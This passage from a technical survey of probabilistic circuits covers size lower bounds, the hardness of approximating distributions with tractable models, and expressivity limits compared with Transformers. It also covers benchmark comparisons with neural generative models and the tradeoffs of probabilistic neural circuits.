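Marginals of this distribution are easy to compute. To find the probability that some roads are present and others absent, one merges the towns at the two ends of each present road, deletes each absent road, and counts the spanning trees of what is left, as a fraction of all the spanning trees of the original map. A theorem that goes back to Kirchhoff gives the count as the determinant of a matrix, and for n variables the running time grows roughly as n to the power 1.19. With three towns there are three trees, each leaving out one road. Merging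 two of the towns leaves two parallel roads and so two trees, so any given road is present with probability 2/3.

Yet any smooth and decomposable circuit for this distribution, however deep, needs more than 2^(m/30240) nodes when m is at least 20. The proof uses no unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

1. A circuit with s nodes equals a sum of at most s² terms g × h. In each term, g and h are never negative and depend on separate sets of roads, and each set contains between a third and two thirds of all the roads.
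2. Since no term is negative, no term can cancel another. Each one must therefore be zero for every set of roads that isn't a spanning tree.
3. Colour the roads that g depends on red and the others blue. Now pick three towns joined by two red roads and one blue one. If g were positive for some red roads that include both of these, and h were positive for some blue roads that include the third, the term would be positive for a set with a loop. So the term must be zero whenever both red roads are present, or zero whenever the blue road is. The same holds with the colours swapped.
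4. At least m³/60 triangles have two colours, and each one imposes such a restriction. A random spanning tree satisfies all of them with a probability of at most 2^(−m/15120), so a single term covers at most that share of the trees.
5. Covering all the trees takes at least 2^(m/15120) terms. A circuit with s nodes supplies at most s² terms, so s is at least the square root of this number.

The determinant escapes the argument because it subtracts as well as adds.

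The bound describes how circuit size grows, but it is of little use for circuits of ordinary size. It exceeds a million nodes only when there are about 600,000 towns, or 180 billion variables. Martens and Medabalimi expect a tighter analysis to lower the constant a great deal.

They also ask whether the distributions people want to model differ in kind from this one. Peharz calls such arguments "not fully conclusive", since circuits have kept improving and often compete well with models that lack exact inference. The proof also assumes that each input node covers a single variable. Peharz's definition allows an input node to cover several, so a circuit could consist of one node that holds the whole spanning-tree distribution and uses the determinant to compute its marginals. The counterexample would then no longer apply, but the user would already have to know what to put in the node.

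### Whether a small error helps

A circuit learned from data only has to approximate the true distribution. Leland and Choi asked whether allowing a fixed error removes the size problem. They measured the error mainly by total variation, which can't exceed 1.

The paper's first theorem covers every model whose marginals are easy to compute, whether or not it is a circuit. Finding such a model whose total variation distance from a given distribution is less than 1/4 is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula f over variables X₁ to Xₙ into a distribution. It adds a variable Y and makes the distribution uniform over the assignments where either Y is true and f holds, or Y is false and all the Xs are true.

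If f has no solution, only one assignment is possible, and Y is true with probability 0. If f has a solution, Y is true with probability at least 1/2. A model within 1/4 of this distribution would give Y a probability below 1/4 when f has no solution and above 1/4 when it has one. One marginal query would then determine whether f has a solution, which is the standard NP-hard problem.

The theorem extends to a family of other distances and also applies to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which maximum-likelihood training minimises. A divergence below 1/8 (in natural-log units) guarantees a total variation distance below 1/4, so achieving such a low divergence is also hard.

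Leland and Choi conclude that small circuits can't approximate every distribution unless P = NP. The reduction shows only that no fast method can always find the approximation, which is slightly weaker because a small circuit might exist even if no one can find it quickly.

Closeness in total variation also doesn't guarantee accurate answers to individual queries. Suppose that a patient's observed test results have a probability of 0.001, and that all patients with these results belong to class 1. An approximation that moves them all to class 0 changes the distribution by only 0.001 in total variation, but it gives this patient's wrong class a probability of 1. More generally, Leland and Choi prove that however small the distance, the ratio between a true marginal and its approximation can be arbitrarily large. Conditional queries divide by the probability of the observed values, so they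 are most vulnerable to these errors when those values are rare.

### What determinism and a shared tree add to the bill

Leland and Choi's other main theorem concerns circuits that are both decomposable and deterministic, again with total variation as the distance. It uses a distribution over n by n grids of zeros and ones. A row is good if its number of ones is a multiple of 3. A grid passes the row test if it has an odd number of good rows, and the column test works the same way for columns. The distribution gives positive probability to exactly those grids that pass at least one test.

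Each test is easy by itself. A circuit that goes through the grid row by row has to track only six combinations of the current row's remainder after division by 3 and whether the number of good rows so far is odd. A circuit that goes column by column handles the column test in the same way. A sum node with one branch for each test then covers the whole distribution, and the circuit's size grows only as n².

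This circuit isn't deterministic, because a grid that passes both tests makes both branches positive. Removing the overlap from one branch would require checking rows and columns at the same time. Leland and Choi prove that any deterministic and decomposable circuit that approximates this distribution to within a total variation distance of roughly 1/16 must have a size exponential in n. This result needs no assumption about P and NP. A user who wants exact most probable completions may therefore have to accept an enormous circuit or a poor fit. Classification with missing features needs only marginals and avoids this problem.

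A shared variable tree can make a circuit larger in a different way. Suppose a table has 20 independent pairs of yes-or-no columns, and the two columns in each pair, aᵢ and bᵢ, are always equal. A tree that keeps each pair together needs one small sum per pair, with 40 branches in total. A tree that first separates all the a's from all the b's needs about a million branches at the top, one for each of the 2²⁰ possible settings, because the two sides are independent within a branch.

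Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, measure this with the separation rank, the smallest number of products g(a)h(b) that add up to a given function. In the example, this rank is 2²⁰ for the split between a's and b's and 1 for a split that keeps the pairs together. They prove that a circuit can match the separation rank of a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on splits that follow the circuit's tree. This capacity doesn't carry over to splits that cut across the tree. In a Transformer, which parts of the input interact depends on the input itself, whereas the circuit's tree is the same for every input.

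Choosing a good tree solves the problem if all the data share one pattern of dependence. If the columns pair up differently in half of the rows, one tree may not suit both halves. A circuit without a shared tree can give each pattern its own branch. Zhao and colleagues prove that decomposable circuits are strictly more expressive than structured-decomposable ones, but describe training the more expressive circuits effectively as an open problem. Giving up the shared tree would also undermine the methods from earlier sections that rely on it: exact expected predictions for regression circuits, the batch test for unfamiliar data and PETER's hardening against noise.

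Martens and Medabalimi show that circuits in which no node has more than one parent are less efficient than circuits that reuse their nodes. The credal robustness check was fast for these one-parent circuits, so getting that speed can also require a larger circuit.

### Why mixtures struggle with photographs

All these bounds concern specially constructed distributions. In photographs, the difficulty already appears with two neighbouring pixels. If they always have the same brightness and all 256 levels are equally common, an ideal compressor needs 8 bits for the pair, or 4 bits per pixel. This average, called bits per dimension, equals −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in x, and lower is better.

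A sum node over products treats the pixels as independent within each component. With 16 components, each can cover a band of 16 brightness levels. The first pixel then determines the second pixel's band but not its exact level, so encoding the second takes another 4 bits. The pair takes 12 bits, or 6 bits per dimension instead of 4.

The 16 components captured log₂ 16 = 4 of the 8 bits of information that the pixels share. In general, a mixture of h such components can carry at most log₂ h bits of information between the two sides of a split. Each extra bit requires twice as many components, and the two halves of a photograph can share many bits.

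Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, found that trained circuits don't use all the capacity they have. They trained hidden Chow-Liu trees, in which a tree of hidden variables passes information between pixels, on 16 by 16 crops from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. With 2,048 states per hidden variable, the limit on the information passed between two parts of a crop is 11 bits. Averaged over 563 ways of dividing the crop in two, the trained circuit carried 3.62 bits. A neural network estimated that the two parts share an average of 8.37 bits in the real images, and this method tends to underestimate. Doubling the number of states raised the limit by one bit but added only 0.23 bits on average. The shortfall at this size must therefore come partly from training.

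Mixtures are also limited in modelling text, because a mixture can't give a token (a word or piece of a word) a higher probability than its most favourable component does. Zhao and colleagues tested models with up to 128 hidden states on a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each state can give more than half of its probability to at most one token, so a circuit with 128 states can predict at most 128 different tokens with more than 50% confidence, however clear the context is. A Transformer avoids this limit by giving each token a score and exponentiating the scores.

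### How far scaling has come

Much of the progress has come from making circuits larger. Early implementations followed irregular graphs node by node, which is inefficient on graphics processors. Einsum networks, introduced in 2020, arrange the nodes in layers and compute each layer with a few large array operations, according to ICLR Blogposts. PyJuice, a 2024 software library that Shao and Liu used for their experiments, also processes nodes in blocks.

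If every one of h sum nodes connects to all h nodes below it, the layer has h² weights, however fast the software is. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these dense layers with a sparser pattern. It arranges the h nodes in a square grid and mixes them first within each column and then within each row, so every output can still depend on every input. With 16 nodes, this takes 64 + 64 = 128 weights instead of 256. With 262,144 nodes, it takes 1/256 as many weights as a dense layer, and training memory falls from 288 to 65 gigabytes.

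This two-step pattern comes from multiplying circuits. When two circuits share a variable tree, the weights of their product follow the pattern exactly, with some weights repeated. Zhang and colleagues let the repeated weights vary independently. They also found that a large circuit trains better if it starts as the product of smaller trained ones.

The text experiments used hidden Markov models, which are chain-shaped circuits. The sparser layers allowed the number of hidden states to increase from 32,768 to 524,288 on text8, a set of Wikipedia text containing only 26 letters and the space. The experiments also included LM1B, a billion-word collection on which the measure is perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict as the real next token.

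| Model | Type | text8, bits per character | LM1B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense hidden Markov model | Circuit | 1.69 | 320.8 |
| Monarch hidden Markov model | Circuit | 1.57 | 190.3 |
| D3PM (2021) | Neural diffusion | 1.61 or less | 137.9 or less |
| SEDD (2024) | Neural diffusion | 1.47 or less | 40.2 or less |

On single characters, the larger circuit is close to the neural models, and it generates text about 200 times faster than D3PM. On whole words, it remains far behind SEDD. The comparison does not include Transformers that predict one token after another, as most current language models do.

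The image results are in bits per dimension. The circuits model the images after a lossless colour conversion, so their figures are comparable with results on the original colours. Zhang and colleagues also report 4.01 for ImageNet32 after a lossy conversion, but that figure isn't comparable with the neural models' results.

| Model | Type | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPC (2024) | Circuit | 5.08 | 5.05 |
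| Shao and Liu (2026) | Circuit | 4.64 | Not reported |
| Monarch circuit (2025) | Circuit | 4.62 | 4.33 |
| RealNVP (2017) | Neural | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow (2018) | Neural | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| VDM (2021) | Neural | 3.72 | 3.40 |

In these figures, the best circuit trails a neural model from 2017, and files compressed with the circuit would be 24% larger than with VDM. VDM is five years old, so the gap to the best current models is probably larger. These results don't support the claim in ICLR Blogposts that Einsum networks rival neural generative models on benchmarks like ImageNet.

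Both newer circuits also divide the picture into pieces and treat them as independent. Zhang and colleagues use patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and Shao and Liu use quarters of 16 by 16. This probably accounts for part of the gap. It also matters for missing inputs, because such a circuit cannot use the surrounding pieces to infer a missing one.

Adding states helps less and less. Shao and Liu found that going from 16 to 32 states raised the log-likelihood of a crop by 97, while going from 512 to 1,024 raised it by only 13. They attribute part of the problem to the starting weights. If all the components of a mixture start out identical, they receive identical updates, so standard training keeps them identical and the mixture never learns any dependence. Random starting weights make the components differ, but some work better than others.

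Shao and Liu therefore train from several starting points for two passes through the data and check how decisively each circuit assigns images to components. They discard starts that spread the images over too few components and keep the most decisive of the rest. In a pool of 19 starts, the chosen circuit's final log-likelihood was within 1.3 units per crop of the best. Choosing both the tree and the start this way improved the result on complete ImageNet32 images by 0.011 bits per dimension, while the gap to VDM is about 0.9 bits per dimension.

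Probabilistic circuits are further behind at classifying natural photographs. Braun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings from their autoencoding circuit, and it reached 2.97% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 6.60% for the ordinary neural autoencoder. Both models had learned to reconstruct pictures rather than classify them, so neither figure shows what a dedicated classifier could do. ConvNeXt scored 86.2% on ImageNet in the calibration tests described earlier. When pixels were missing, the circuit stayed at 2.97% and the neural autoencoder fell to 5.54%, which was still more accurate than the circuit.

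### Giving up some queries for a better fit

Someone who doesn't need every marginal can relax the constraints. Zhao and colleagues changed only the last step of a hidden Markov model, which normally mixes one word distribution per hidden state. Their variant passes the log-probabilities of the states through a linear layer and exponentiates the result, as a Transformer does. On Penn Treebank, a small text collection, it did about as well as a two-layer Transformer. On a larger set of Wikipedia text, it did clearly better than the ordinary hidden Markov model but worse than the Transformer. The variant predicts the next word from all the earlier ones. Its last step is no longer a weighted sum, so a sum over missing earlier words can't pass through it.

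*Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) goes further and puts small neural networks inside the circuit. The variables are ordered, and a network computes each sum node's weights, which still add up to 1, from parts of the circuit that cover earlier variables.

The two-feature circuit from earlier shows what this does to marginals. Leave out the class and let X₁ come before X₂. X₁ is 1 with probability 0.54. A network takes x₁ and returns ω, the weight of component A for X₂, so that

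p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) × [ω(x₁) A(x₂) + (1 − ω(x₁)) B(x₂)]

To match the original circuit, ω has to be 0.917 when X₁ is 1 and 0.120 when X₁ is 0. If X₂ is missing, A and B both return 1. The weights add up to 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the result is p(x₁), as in an ordinary circuit.

If X₁ is missing instead, the network has no input. The only general remedy is to run it for both values of X₁ and add up the results. With 30 missing binary features at the start of the order, that could take a billion runs. Exact marginals can therefore be computed efficiently only if no missing variable comes before an observed one. Efficient conditional queries similarly require the observed variables to come first, then the ones to predict, and then the ones to sum out.

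For images, Zuidberg Dos Martires orders the pixels in nested blocks. In a 4 by 4 picture, the order takes the four pixels of the top left quarter row by row, then those of the top right, bottom left and bottom right quarters in the same way. The model can sum out the lower half and keep the upper half, but it can't sum out the upper half and keep the lower. Nor is it guaranteed to be able to sum out the top left pixel alone. Pixels deleted at random, as in the tests on handwritten digits, would almost never fit this order.

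In return, the model fits images much better. The table gives bits per dimension on three sets of small greyscale images. The ordinary circuit has the same layout as the neural one, but its weights are fixed. The sparse circuit is a hidden Chow-Liu tree with a learned graph, and the random circuit uses the design from the missing-pixel tests.

| Dataset | Neural circuit | Ordinary circuit | Sparse circuit | Random circuit |
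|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.14 | 1.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.51 | 3.66 | 3.27 | 4.29 |
| EMNIST letters | 1.33 | 2.07 | 1.58 | 2.73 |
| Parameters | 2.8 million | 2.6 million | 7.0 million | 7.0 million |

On MNIST, the neural circuit uses about 350 fewer bits per digit than the ordinary circuit. Most of this reduction comes from its neural networks. An older design, the sum-product-quotient network, has the same restrictions on marginals but computes its weights with a fixed formula, and it scored 1.20. The neural circuit also beat two neural compression models from 2019, which scored 1.27 and 1.90.

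Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which values are missing. In a forecast, the missing values are the future ones, so the order fits the task. Any entry can be missing from a medical record, so the ordinary circuit keeps its advantage there. CircuITS and C2MF avoid the restriction because their networks take input only from outside the circuit, so every marginal of the variables inside the circuit stays exact.

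The better fit didn't carry over to classification. The neural circuit reached 98.04% accuracy on MNIST and 88.84% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly below the random circuit's 98.29% and 89.89%. The neural circuit classified every MNIST training image correctly, and Zuidberg Dos Martires suspects it lacked effective protection against overfitting. These classifiers were trained on cross-entropy alone, so the test doesn't show whether a neural circuit that also learned the distribution of the images would classify them better.
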